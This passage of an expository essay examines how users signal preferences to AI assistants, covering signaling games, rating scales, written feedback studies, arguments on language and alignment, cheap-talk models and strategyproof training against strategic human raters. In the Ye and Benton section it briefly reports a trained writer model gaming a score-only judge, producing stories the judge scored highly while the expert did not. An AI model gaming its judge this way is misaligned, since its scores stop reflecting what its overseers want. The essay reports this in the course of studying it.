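The last result is the best in this comparison, but it comes from a very large number of spare signals. Eight symbols form 64 different pairs, and messages can be longer than two symbols. In four-state games with two symbols, the average message was 2.61 symbols long, although two would have been enough. When each symbol carried a penalty of a tenth of the reward for success, the average fell to 1.82 symbols, and none of the 100 runs failed. A small penalty can therefore discourage needless length without preventing communication, at least if all the states are equally common.

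### Receivers that learn the parts

Barrett's receiver has one urn for each of the four pairs of signals, so it learns "circle, then square" as a single unit and has no record of what the circle alone contributes. People, by contrast, would probably read the buttons for length and tone as two separate pieces of information.

Freeborn shows how to test whether a receiver understands the parts of a combined signal: replace one part after the players have learned the code. In the example, the senders describe a professor's clothes as a dress or a suit, and as red or blue. One sender then starts saying "rouge" instead of "red". A receiver that understood the parts would still know from "rouge dress" that the professor is wearing a dress. The standard receiver has no urn for this pair, so it learns nothing about the clothes from it.

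Four equally likely combinations hold 2 bits, and half of the messages contain the new word. The standard receiver loses both bits in those messages, for an average loss of 1 bit per message. A receiver that knows the parts loses only the color, so its average loss is half a bit. Freeborn's simulations show losses close to these calculated values.

Freeborn then builds two receivers that do learn the parts. The first, which Freeborn calls minimalist, has an urn for each single signal. After a success with "red dress", it adds a ball for that outfit to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn. The "red" urn ends up with equal numbers of balls for the red dress and the red suit, and the "dress" urn with equal numbers for the red dress and the blue dress. If the receiver pooled the two urns and drew a ball, it would pick the red dress half the time and the red suit and the blue dress a quarter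 of the time each.

The minimalist receiver therefore needs a rule that exaggerates the lead of the best option. Freeborn uses a form of the softmax function, in which the chance of choosing option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

where $x_i$ measures the support for the option and a smaller "temperature" $T$ favors the leader more strongly. If the supports are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, a temperature of 0.05 raises the chance of the right choice from 50 to almost 99 percent. Freeborn observes that this receiver amounts to a very simple neural network, with the signals as inputs and the acts as outputs.

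The second receiver, the generalist, keeps count of the single signals, the pairs, and the acts that succeeded with each. It can treat an unknown word as independent of the rest of the message, so that "rouge dress" still means a dress of some color. In Freeborn's simulations, a generalist that did this lost only about half a bit of information, but it recovered more slowly than one that started over, because its urns were already full of rewards from earlier learning.

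Neither receiver prevents pooling in every case. Like the standard receiver, the generalist chooses its acts from its records of whole pairs, and Freeborn notes that it reaches a signaling system exactly as often. It would therefore fail in about a quarter of runs of Barrett's game. Its advantage is that it handles changes to a signal better.

The minimalist receiver cannot learn some ways of combining parts. Freeborn suggests that such receivers could also learn other ways of combining parts, including "one or the other but not both", but only the generalist could learn that one. Suppose the assistant should give more detail when the user's two presses differ and less when they match. After any single press, such as a first press of the circle, more detail and less detail are right equally often. The minimalist's urns therefore give it no guidance, although the two presses together completely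 determine the right answer.

Generalizing from one state to similar ones can also hinder learning. Brinkhorst tested learners that applied part of each reward to similar states, in a game that rewarded only exact matches. When they applied a tenth of the reward to each of two neighboring states, all 100 runs ended below 80 percent success. But a neural network in the same thesis learned signaling systems more often than urn learners did, and it could communicate about new states that resembled familiar ones.

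Freeborn emphasizes that these are difficulties for model learners. In the experiments Freeborn reviews, people quickly arrived at signals with reusable parts and could interpret combinations they had never seen. So if an assistant misreads a user's combined feedback, the cause is more likely to be how the assistant learns than how the user signals.

### Finer scales and separate ratings

Adding levels to a rating scale adds spare signals, which can fail in the same way. Suppose a company replaces five stars with ten. The most a rating can convey rises from 2.32 to 3.32 bits. But if a user has five degrees of satisfaction and picks at random between two neighboring numbers for each, a rating still conveys at most 2.32 bits, and the extra bit is noise. A user might also spread seven of the ten levels over degrees of contentment and use the lowest three interchangeably for answers that are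 wrong and answers that are too long. As in the code with five buttons, most of the signals would then mean "fine," and the company couldn't tell the two complaints apart.

The assistant also has to respond differently to the new levels. If its designers count 8 and above as good and everything else as bad, a ten-point rating conveys no more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user chose the number carefully.

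Asking about accuracy and length separately looks more promising, because the form itself then keeps the two complaints apart. If each question has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and all four combinations are equally common, the ratings convey up to 2 bits. Many training methods need a single reward, though, so the designers might add the ratings together:

| Accuracy | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|
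| up | up | 2 |
| up | down | 1 |
| down | up | 1 |
| down | down | 0 |

The total conveys 1.5 bits. The missing half bit would distinguish an accurate answer that was too long from a wrong answer of the right length, which was the purpose of the second question. Here the designers created the pooling, and the user cannot undo it, however careful they are.

An assistant that keeps the ratings separate can also learn what they mean from fewer examples. Suppose it needs to see each signal 30 times, and users choose all the levels equally often. Two five-point ratings have 25 combinations, so an assistant that learns each combination separately needs about 750 rated answers. One that learns the parts needs about 150, because every answer provides an example for both scales. With a third five-point rating, the assistant that learns combinations needs about 3,750, while the one that learns the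 parts still needs about 150. Learning the parts is enough only if they have the same meaning in every combination. If a user objects to brevity only when the answer is also technical, an assistant that learns just the parts will miss this.

Users may also fail to rate accuracy and length separately. Someone annoyed by a wrong answer may mark it down for length as well. If each rating is positive half the time and the two agree on 90 percent of answers, the pair conveys at most 1.47 bits instead of 2. If they always agree, the second rating adds nothing. High agreement alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because the assistant's accurate answers might also tend to be the right length. A designer could test this by showing users some answers that are accurate but far too long and others that are short but wrong. Users who mark both kinds down on both questions are not rating accuracy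 and length separately.

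## What natural language adds

A user who can write "right answer, but far too long" doesn't need a form with separate questions about accuracy and length. In one sense, a sentence is a button in a very large set. If a user only chose among a thousand equally likely sentences, each could convey up to 10 bits, about four times as much as a five-star rating. But two preferences can still share a signal in a large set, and language differs from buttons in other ways besides the number of signals.

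Words in a natural language have meanings before a conversation starts. When a user types "brief", the user and the language model don't have to establish its meaning by trial and error, because other speakers have already settled it and the model has learned much of it from text. In the three-style game, the user and model would start close to a signaling system.

Language also has shared rules for combining words. A request like "Brief, unless I ask about medication" may be new to both sides, but they already know what the words mean and how they fit together. Learners that combine abstract signals have to work out those meanings and rules from rewards.

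Finally, people can use words to talk about signals. Suppose the user and the assistant use the code in which the circle stands for both brief and step-by-step answers. If the assistant asks "Brief or step by step?" whenever it sees a circle, the user's reply supplies the missing bit. This raises the information conveyed from 0.92 bits to the full 1.58. The user could also announce that the triangle will mean "step by step" from now on. That changes both sides' rules at once, which is hard to do by trial and error.

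### Repair in real conversations

Chatbot users often correct misunderstandings in this way. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users refined an earlier request or commented on the answer in 26.5 percent of messages, repeated a request unchanged in 4.8 percent, and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25 percent. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of messages were refinements or comments. These averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

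Estimates of how much feedback users give differ between studies. In *WildReward* (2026), another language model classified 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection as 17 percent negative, 1 percent positive and 82 percent neither. In Jin and colleagues' data, refinements and comments make up 36 percent of follow-ups. Their figure is probably higher because they included implicit feedback. For example, they treat "Could you provide more details?" as a sign of dissatisfaction, though a user might ask this after a good answer.

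It is harder to tell how often the repairs work. *DRIFT* (2025) describes 88,920 conversations, 10,632 of which contain signs of dissatisfaction. The researchers collected only 491 cases in which a revised answer satisfied a user who had been dissatisfied. But users rarely express satisfaction, so this count probably misses most successful repairs.

### Whether alignment requires language

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that language is indispensable. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, defends the claim that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment, meaning a dependable match between an AI system's objectives and people's values. The main argument has three premises:

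1. Aligning AI is a principal-agent problem, the kind that can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally problems of transferring information, rather than of conflicting values.
3. Language is a uniquely robust and flexible way to transfer information, as specifically as anyone needs.

LaCroix adds that the more complex the missing information is, the richer the channel has to be. Complex cases of alignment therefore require language.

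The first premise is open to doubt because employers and AI developers face different tasks. An employer has to take an employee's interests as given and look for a contract under which good work serves those interests. A developer shapes the agent's objectives through training, and could in principle build an agent whose objectives match the principal's. LaCroix defines the alignment problem broadly enough to cover both cases, as any delegation to an artificial agent in which objectives differ or information is unequal. But broadening the definition makes the economics of contracts less informative about AI.

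LaCroix supports the second premise with two cases. In a standard economic model, a principal who has all the agent's information can write a contract that makes even an agent with opposed interests do what the principal wants, so conflicting values are not enough to cause a problem. The second case shows that they aren't necessary either. Suppose the principal picks a number and both parties win if the agent guesses it. Their interests coincide, but the agent will usually guess wrong. LaCroix notes in a footnote that simple signaling games have a similar structure, but doesn't otherwise use them in the argument.

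The two cases involve different information. The employer lacks facts about the agent, such as its skills or how hard it works, while the guesser doesn't know what the principal wants. A user can tell the guesser what they want, but a principal who needs facts about the agent may have to rely on the agent's own reports. An agent with conflicting interests may have reason to misreport, so conflicting values can themselves keep the principal from getting the information. The economic result also assumes that someone can enforce the contract, and LaCroix acknowledges that it comes from an idealized model.

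The guessing game also counts against a simple reading of the third premise, because with ten possible numbers and ten buttons, the two players can communicate perfectly without language. LaCroix accepts that simple channels can align simple values and bases the case for language on compositionality, which means building new meanings out of familiar parts. But computer code and mathematical notation are compositional too, and some wishes, such as for a particular tune or shade of blue, are easier to show than to describe.

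Creatures without language also cooperate. A shepherd directs a dog with whistles. Infants who can't yet talk will hand an adult an object out of the adult's reach. Some ants farm fungus, a complicated job that they divide among thousands of workers. LaCroix could reply that these goals are simple or fixed, and that nobody can ask an ant colony to grow something else. But LaCroix would then need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on language. If "complex" means "too complex for anything but language", the claim is true by definition. The ants are the hardest case, because evolution gave them common interests without any of them describing a goal, and training might do the same for a machine.

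LaCroix thinks present language models learn the form of language without its meaning, and is pessimistic about them. But LaCroix writes that the argument requires only functional understanding. By that standard, a model understands a request if its behavior changes appropriately when a user explains what they want. Models often meet this standard when they revise an answer in line with a user's comment. LaCroix says that if a language model understood and brought us closer to aligned AI, this would support the claim that language is necessary for alignment. This is consistent, since only alignment without language could refute the claim. It also means that the success or failure of language models is little evidence of whether the claim is true.

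A second argument is that fixed objectives are too rigid. Early AI programs were brittle because programmers had to write out every rule. Today's systems learn their behavior, but designers still fix the objective, and LaCroix thinks only language can make objectives flexible enough. A system could try to infer people's objectives by watching them, but many different objectives would explain the same behavior, and asking is faster. This shows that language is useful, not that it is necessary. LaCroix allows that the arguments may establish only that language is highly valuable for alignment, a weaker claim that is easier to test.

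### Instructions and descriptions

A person can tell a learner what to do or what they value. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared the two in a mushroom-picking game. Each mushroom is green, red or blue, and also spotted, solid or striped, which makes nine kinds. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. A tourist visits one or more patches, each with three kinds of mushroom, and picks one mushroom per patch. A guide knows all the values but sees only the first patch, and can give the tourist one piece of advice.

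The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green one". The tourist follows it if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. Or the guide can give a description, such as "green is worth 2", which helps in any patch that has a green mushroom. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, a series of separate choices in which the options vary but no choice affects the later ones. If the tourist visits $H$ patches, the value of a piece of advice $u$ is

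$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the first patch and $U_{\text{future}}$ the average over all possible patches.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted green mushroom (worth 3), a solid green one (worth 2) and a striped blue one (worth −3). The tourist earns 3 there with the instruction, but about 2.5 with the description, because the tourist can't tell which green one is better. But the spotted green mushroom appears in only a third of patches, so in later patches the tourist averages 0.75 with the instruction and 1.28 with the description. The expected totals in the table account for the slight randomness that Sumers and colleagues assume in the tourist's choices.

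| Patches visited | "Take the spotted green one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 6.32 |

In their simulations of all 84 possible first patches, instructions were likewise better when the tourist had one choice, and descriptions were better when the tourist had many. Instructions also became more useful as the number of mushrooms in a patch grew, because a single feature then identifies the best mushroom less often.

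Sumers and colleagues then asked people to be the guides. The 99 participants who passed comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists, who had one, two or four patches to visit. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch and descriptions to the others.

The researchers fed the resulting 2,772 pieces of advice to several simulated listeners. A literal listener takes the advice at face value. A pragmatic listener also considers why a guide would have given it, and works backwards to the values:

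$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

Here $w$ is the set of feature values, $s$ is the patch the guide can see, and $P(u \mid w, s, H)$ is the probability that a helpful guide would give advice $u$. This listener isn't told how many patches the guide had in mind, so it allows for every possible number. Other versions of the listener assume a number or are given the correct one.

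| Listener | Average reward in a new patch | Reward missed over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | not reported | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener given all the values would earn 1.75 in a new patch, and one choosing at random would earn 0. For the last column, each listener then learned from the rewards of its own choices, so those results can reflect both advice and experience.

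The pragmatic listener's advantage came entirely from instructions. Compared with the literal listener, the pragmatic listener that inferred the number of patches earned 0.42 more per patch after an instruction and 0.07 less after a description. An instruction gives no explicit information about other mushrooms, so the listener has a lot to infer. With descriptions, the listener overestimated how often guides would exaggerate when that would lead to a better choice, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2. People usually gave the true value.

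For an AI assistant, "make this shorter" is an instruction and "I prefer short answers" is a description. The experiment suggests that an assistant can learn something lasting from an instruction if it considers whether the user was thinking beyond the current answer. But participants could not hold a conversation. They chose their advice from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, whose meanings the researchers had taught them. They could also look up the value of every mushroom, whereas people giving feedback about their own preferences have no list of values to consult.

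### Training on written feedback

Written feedback can improve a model without conveying anything about a person's preferences. "Step 3 has an error" is a hint about the task and would help whoever had asked, while "I don't want to see the steps" is information about one user. Hints can greatly speed up learning. A learner guessing a six-digit code may need a million guesses if it finds out only whether each guess is right, but at most 55 if it also learns which digit is the first wrong one. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) similarly argues that in reasoning tasks, learning from written critiques is never harder than learning from rewards if the critiques contain enough information about the reward. It also argues that with right-or-wrong rewards alone, the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

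Some of the reported gains clearly come from hints. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, simulated users identified which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without correcting it. A model revised the solutions, and training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

Their main experiment comes closer to preferences. A model rewrote unsatisfactory answers using what WildChat users had said next, and was then trained to favor the rewrites over the originals. The model also received a short written profile of each user. The trained model was better at personalization and at following instructions than the alternatives, including one that rewrote answers without seeing the users' comments. That comparison helps isolate the comments' effect, but many comments probably mixed hints with preferences. Some comments also did not fit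 the answers, because users had been responding to ChatGPT and the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's.

Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, compared written feedback with scores from the same source. Each question in their data comes with a longer account by the person who asked it. The answering model never received this account. In one method, a program scored 16 candidate answers by how well they covered the points in the account, and the answering model learned to imitate the best. In the other, a feedback model used the account to comment on the answering model's answer, the answering model revised it, and training taught the answering model to produce the revision directly.

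| Topic | Trained on scores | Trained on written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 0.358 | 0.345 |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 0.462 | 0.529 |
| Society and culture | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| Average | 0.442 | 0.469 |

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a model given no information about the user averaged 0.416. Both methods started from the same account, so the written feedback can't have contained more information about the user than the account did, but it conveyed more of that information than choosing the best of 16 answers did. That choice conveys at most 4 bits per question in each round of training, and it can't add a point that all 16 answers missed.

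The comments still contained hints as well as preferences. In one example, the person wanted to know how to tell when a slow-simmered turkey stock is done. The feedback model generated a request for signs that the stock is ready, which matched that preference, but it also added suggestions for clear sections and a timeline for different kinds of bones. Since no person wrote the feedback, the experiment doesn't show how well users' own comments would work.

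The clearest comparison with ratings comes from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Ye and Benton trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, would like, with the stronger model standing in for a human expert. Because expert attention is scarce, the small model learned mostly from a judge of its own size, which the researchers trained to imitate the expert and updated at intervals. When the small model trained directly on the expert's scores, its stories' scores rose by 39 points out of 100. Ye and Benton measured how much of this gain each kind of judge recovered.

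A judge trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 training steps after every update. The writer learned to produce stories that the judge scored highly and the expert did not. A judge trained on the expert's full written assessments recovered the whole gain from the same amount of data. Judges trained on less than a sixth as much data recovered about 80 percent, and including a score alongside the expert's written reasons made no measurable difference.

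The expert's comments taught the judge what the expert values, which is preference information, though they may also have made it a better critic in general. The writer never read the comments, so they can't have helped by showing it how to fix a particular story. The score-only judge produced just a number, while the other judges wrote out their reasoning first, so part of their advantage may come from the reasoning itself.

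Written principles did less well. Ye and Benton gave an untrained judge a rubric, a written guide to what the expert looks for, and revised it during training. For stories, this recovered up to 35 percent of the possible gain, compared with 8 percent for a judge that had only the expert's basic grading prompt. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, the rubric recovered about 35 percent and the basic prompt 39 percent. A rubric may be mostly redundant for a more capable judge. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences mean little.

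### What words leave open

People can't describe a preference they don't know they have. They may also recognize a good explanation without being able to say what makes it good, and if an assistant asks why, they might give a reason that sounds plausible but is wrong. A comparison can be a better signal in such cases because it requires only a choice. For example, an assistant could write two versions and ask which one the user prefers.

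One word can also cover several preferences. Suppose three users each ask an assistant to be more concise. One wants half as many words, another wants the background left out, and the third wants the conclusion first and doesn't mind the length. If these wishes are equally common, the request leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which one the user means, as much as there was at the start of the three-button game. Jin and colleagues classified 36 percent of 5,000 WildChat users as preferring concise responses and 50 percent as preferring expansive ones, but each label could cover several preferences like these. They also found users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and quick takeaways in everyday advice, so a request for concise answers may not apply to every topic. The assistant can ask what the user means, but only if it notices the ambiguity, and each question takes some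 of the user's time.

An assistant may also understand a preference but not act on it. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who revealed ten preferences over 20 sessions and had to enforce them in 48 messages. At most ten of those messages can have introduced a new preference, so at least 38 repeated one the user had already stated.

Putting feedback into a model's instructions is not always enough. When Ye and Benton used the expert's comments to improve the writer's prompt instead of training the writer, they recovered none of the possible gain for stories and 25 percent for experiment plans. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose two ways for a model to keep the benefit of feedback when it no longer receives comments. One trains the model to give, on its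 first attempt, the answer it would have given after reading a comment, and the other trains it to predict the comment.

Training can also discard much of what a comment conveys. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) have a judge describe what an answer lacks, then rate the answer by how similar the description is to it in meaning. They report fewer ties and larger differences between ratings than when judges choose a number directly, and developers can still read the comment behind each rating. But the model learns only from the number or the ranking it produces, and two different complaints can lead to the same number.

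## When the person giving feedback wants something else

A user can deliberately misdescribe a preference. Players in Lewis's game have no reason to do this, because both gain from the same answers. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) provides economists' standard model of cheap talk between two sides that want slightly different things.

### A reviewer who wants a little more detail

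Suppose a company hires a reviewer to report how detailed its assistant's answers to some kind of question should be. On a scale from 0 (one sentence) to 1 (a full lesson), the best level for customers is $t$. The reviewer knows $t$, while the company knows only that every value is equally likely. The reviewer sends a report and the company sets a level $y$. Their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{company}} = -(y-t)^2 \qquad U_{\text{reviewer}} = -(y-t-b)^2$$

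The company does best at $y = t$ and the reviewer at $y = t+b$, and both know the bias $b$. If $b = 0.05$, both want more detail when $t$ is higher, and their ideal levels differ by only a twentieth of the scale.

Even so, honest reports can't last. If the company believed every number, the reviewer would report 0.45 when $t$ is 0.40. Once the company learned to subtract 0.05, the reviewer would add 0.10, and so on until the reports bunched up at the top of the scale.

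A stable code has to be coarser. The reviewer prefers the higher of two levels of detail whenever $t+b$ lies above their midpoint, so a reviewer who prefers it at one value of $t$ also prefers it at every larger value. The values of $t$ that lead to the same level therefore form an unbroken interval, and the company learns from a report only which interval $t$ is in. The company's best response is the middle of that interval.

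At the boundary between two intervals, the reviewer must be indifferent between the two reports. A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows what this implies. If two neighboring intervals had the same length, their midpoints would be equally far from the boundary, and a reviewer who wants extra detail would choose the higher one. To restore indifference, the average of the two midpoints has to move up by $b$. With the lower interval fixed, the upper midpoint then has to move up by $2b$, and the top of the upper interval by $4b$. Each interval is thus $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length $\delta$, then $N$ intervals fill the scale when

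$$N\delta + 4b\,\bigl(1 + 2 + \dots + (N-1)\bigr) = N\delta + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

Since $\delta$ must be positive, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1. At $b = 0.05$ it is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the reviewer and the company can use at most three.

| Best level for customers | Share of cases | Level the company sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 13% | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | 33% | 0.30 |
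| 0.47 to 1 | 53% | 0.73 |

The report conveys 1.40 bits. A five-star form can convey up to 2.32 bits and a hundred-point scale up to 6.64, but the reviewer would still convey 1.40 on either, because the additional levels could only repeat the same three messages. The most precise report is the one asking for very little detail. A reviewer who wants extra detail is seldom tempted to send that report falsely, so the company can take it more literally.

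The next table shows the best the two can do at other levels of bias. The last column compares the company's average squared error with its error if it had no report and always set 0.5.

| Bias | Most intervals | Bits conveyed | Squared error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 100% |

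Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria take this interval form for a wider class of payoffs. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct version, so the theorem still holds.

### A limit that learning can't remove

When a user and an assistant with the same interests let two styles share a button, a better code exists, and learners that forget or experiment can find it. The reviewer and the company can also settle on a worse code than they need to. A bias of 0.05 also allows an equilibrium with only two intervals, divided at 0.40, and one in which the company ignores the reports. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most intervals is best for both sides on average. Better learning might therefore take the pair from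 two intervals to three.

Learning can't get the reviewer and the company to four reports. Suppose each report covered a quarter of the scale, and the company responded to them with 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A reviewer who knows that $t$ is 0.24 should send the first report, but wants a level of 0.29. That is closer to 0.375 than to 0.125, so the reviewer sends the second. A company that learns well will notice that the second report now covers lower values and lower its response to it. The four-report code therefore breaks down, and it does so sooner when both sides learn faster.

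The reviewer loses from this too. With three intervals, the average squared error is 0.016 from the company's point of view and 0.018 from the reviewer's. If the reviewer were unable to exaggerate, the company would always set $y = t$, and the errors would fall to 0 for the company and 0.0025 for the reviewer.

### Where a conflict could come from

A user whose ratings affect only their own assistant has little reason to mislead it, as long as it acts in their interest. But the company may want something different, in which case the same model applies with the bias reversed. For example, a user who believes the company wants longer conversations than they do has reason to ask for answers a little shorter than they actually want.

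Raters who train a shared model have a more obvious motive to exaggerate. Suppose five raters think the level of detail should be 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the company uses the average, 0.5. If the fourth rater reports 1 instead of 0.6, the average rises to 0.58, which is close to what that rater wanted. The other raters can also exaggerate, up or down, and the reports would then show which way each rater wants to move the average but little about how far. A coarser scale may therefore lose less information than one would expect. Kawamura, an economist who studies policy decisions made after consulting interested parties, finds that yes-or-no messages are robust when exaggeration is the main source of distortion.

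Paying raters for agreement creates a different conflict. Suppose a company pays a bonus whenever two raters choose the same answer. A rater who prefers answer A but expects 70 percent of the others to choose B will earn the bonus more often by choosing B. If all the raters share that expectation and care only about the bonus, they all choose B, and their choices convey nothing about what any of them prefers. Crawford and Sobel's formula doesn't apply, because these raters don't care what the model does.

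### Rating inflation

Reviewers may also want to spare the person they are rating. The best evidence comes from online marketplaces, where customers and employers rate the people they buy from or hire. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) studied a marketplace where feedback scores had risen so sharply that many were at the top of the scale. Raters had become more satisfied, but the researchers attribute at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise to lower standards. Their slides on *Reputation Inflation* describe ratings from more than 5 million transactions in an online labor market over more than ten years. *Reputation Inflation* (2022), the published article, reports that average seller ratings grew substantially more positive in five marketplaces.

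Their model assumes that raters are worse off when they give bad feedback, and that what counts as bad depends on what future trading partners will infer from it. If most workers have five stars, a four-star rating looks like a warning, so an employer who once gave four for decent work gives five to avoid harming the worker. The next four-star rating then looks even worse. Filippas and colleagues attribute the pressure to inflate ratings to this wish to avoid harm, and point out that ratings are effective because they can do harm.

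One marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback. Raters were candid while it was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public. This supports the explanation that raters inflate scores because of what a low rating does to a worker, since publicity changes that effect but presumably not how well the worker did the job.

Inflation produces pooling, in the technical sense, only when it gives different grades the same rating. If work came in five equally common grades and every rater moved from a scale of one to five stars to one of six to ten, readers could adjust and would lose nothing. Information is lost when ratings cannot go above a fixed maximum. Suppose each grade once had its own number of stars and the raters add one star wherever they can. The best two grades now share five stars, nobody uses one star, and a rating conveys 1.92 bits instead of 2.32. If they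 add two stars, the best three grades share five stars and a rating conveys 1.37 bits. This is partial pooling, and it resembles the reviewer's top interval, which covers more than half the scale.

The 35 to 45 percent figure measures how far standards fell, not how many bits the ratings lost. Some of the loss may be closer to noise than to pooling, because if raters lower their standards at different times, one person's four stars can mean the same as another's five. A reader who knew each rater's habits could remove some of this noise, but could not distinguish between grades that a rater gives the same number of stars.

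It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. Few users worry that a low rating will keep a chatbot from getting more work, but people who grade answers written by other contractors for use as training data might well hesitate to give a low score.

### Raters who steer a shared model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who may answer comparisons as if they had different preferences, to pull a shared model toward their own taste. The designer wants to maximize the raters' average utility. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

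A small case from the proof shows how a rater can gain by misreporting. One rater cares only about detail and another only about humor. (The proof doesn't name the features.) Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humor. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the model learns to give A. Now the first rater pretends to dislike humor as much as they like detail. By these reports, A is worth 0 to the first rater and 0.5 in total, while B is still worth 0.75, so the model learns to give B. The first rater's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

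Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone. Suppose a formal answer is worth 1 to each of nine raters and −1 to a tenth, or 8 in total, and a casual answer with an emoji is worth 0 to everyone. If the tenth rater claims to value emojis at 10, the casual answer wins. The rater can make this claim by choosing the answer with an emoji every time, because a method based on the Bradley-Terry formula treats perfectly consistent choices as a strong preference.

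A strategyproof method prevents this entirely, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. The proof turns the training problem into an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. In their statement of the theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options. Suppose there are ten raters and the method follows the first. That rater's favorite answer may be worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while another answer is worth almost 1 to all ten. The average utility is then 0.1 when it could have been nearly 1. A rule restricted to two fixed answers does no better if nobody likes either of them.

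The bound assumes nothing about how preferences and answers are structured. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, which lets them take the median of the raters' preferences on each feature. In the example of five raters and one scale, the median is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the fourth rater reports 1 instead of 0.6. That rater could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move it further from what they want.

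Raters still have some incentive to misreport, because the designer estimates their preferences from noisy comparisons. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. But each rater's comparisons must cover everything the model might be led to do, including behavior no honest rater would want, because a dishonest rater could steer the model there.

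The upper bound on the method's loss of average utility has two parts. With $k$ raters making $n$ comparisons each, adding raters shrinks the first part as $\sqrt{d/k}$ but increases the second as $k\sqrt{d/n}$. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the total number of comparisons grows eightfold.

Medians also don't reflect how strongly people feel. The first part of the bound relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which doesn't happen in the earlier nut-free recipe example. On average, being nut-free adds 0.12 to a recipe's value, but for the median user, who has no allergy, it subtracts 0.1. A rule that protects the model from exaggeration would therefore also disregard the users with the most at stake, who have no way to prove that they aren't exaggerating.

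These are theorems about what a self-interested rater could do. They don't show how many raters try.

### What reduces the damage

The most direct remedy is to reduce the bias. If the company could make the reviewer care as much about the company's error as about their own, the reviewer's ideal would move halfway, to $t + 0.025$. Four intervals would be possible, with lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the report would convey 1.85 bits instead of 1.40. But the company can pay for accuracy only if it later finds out what customers wanted, and if it could do that easily, it might not need the reviewer. Private feedback removes the fear of harming someone's reputation, but it can't warn the next customer.

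Payment can also leave the payer with little of the benefit. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) considers a professor who recommends students to a recruiter. One student in three is strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. With cheap talk, the professor would recommend everybody, so the recruiter would hire nobody.

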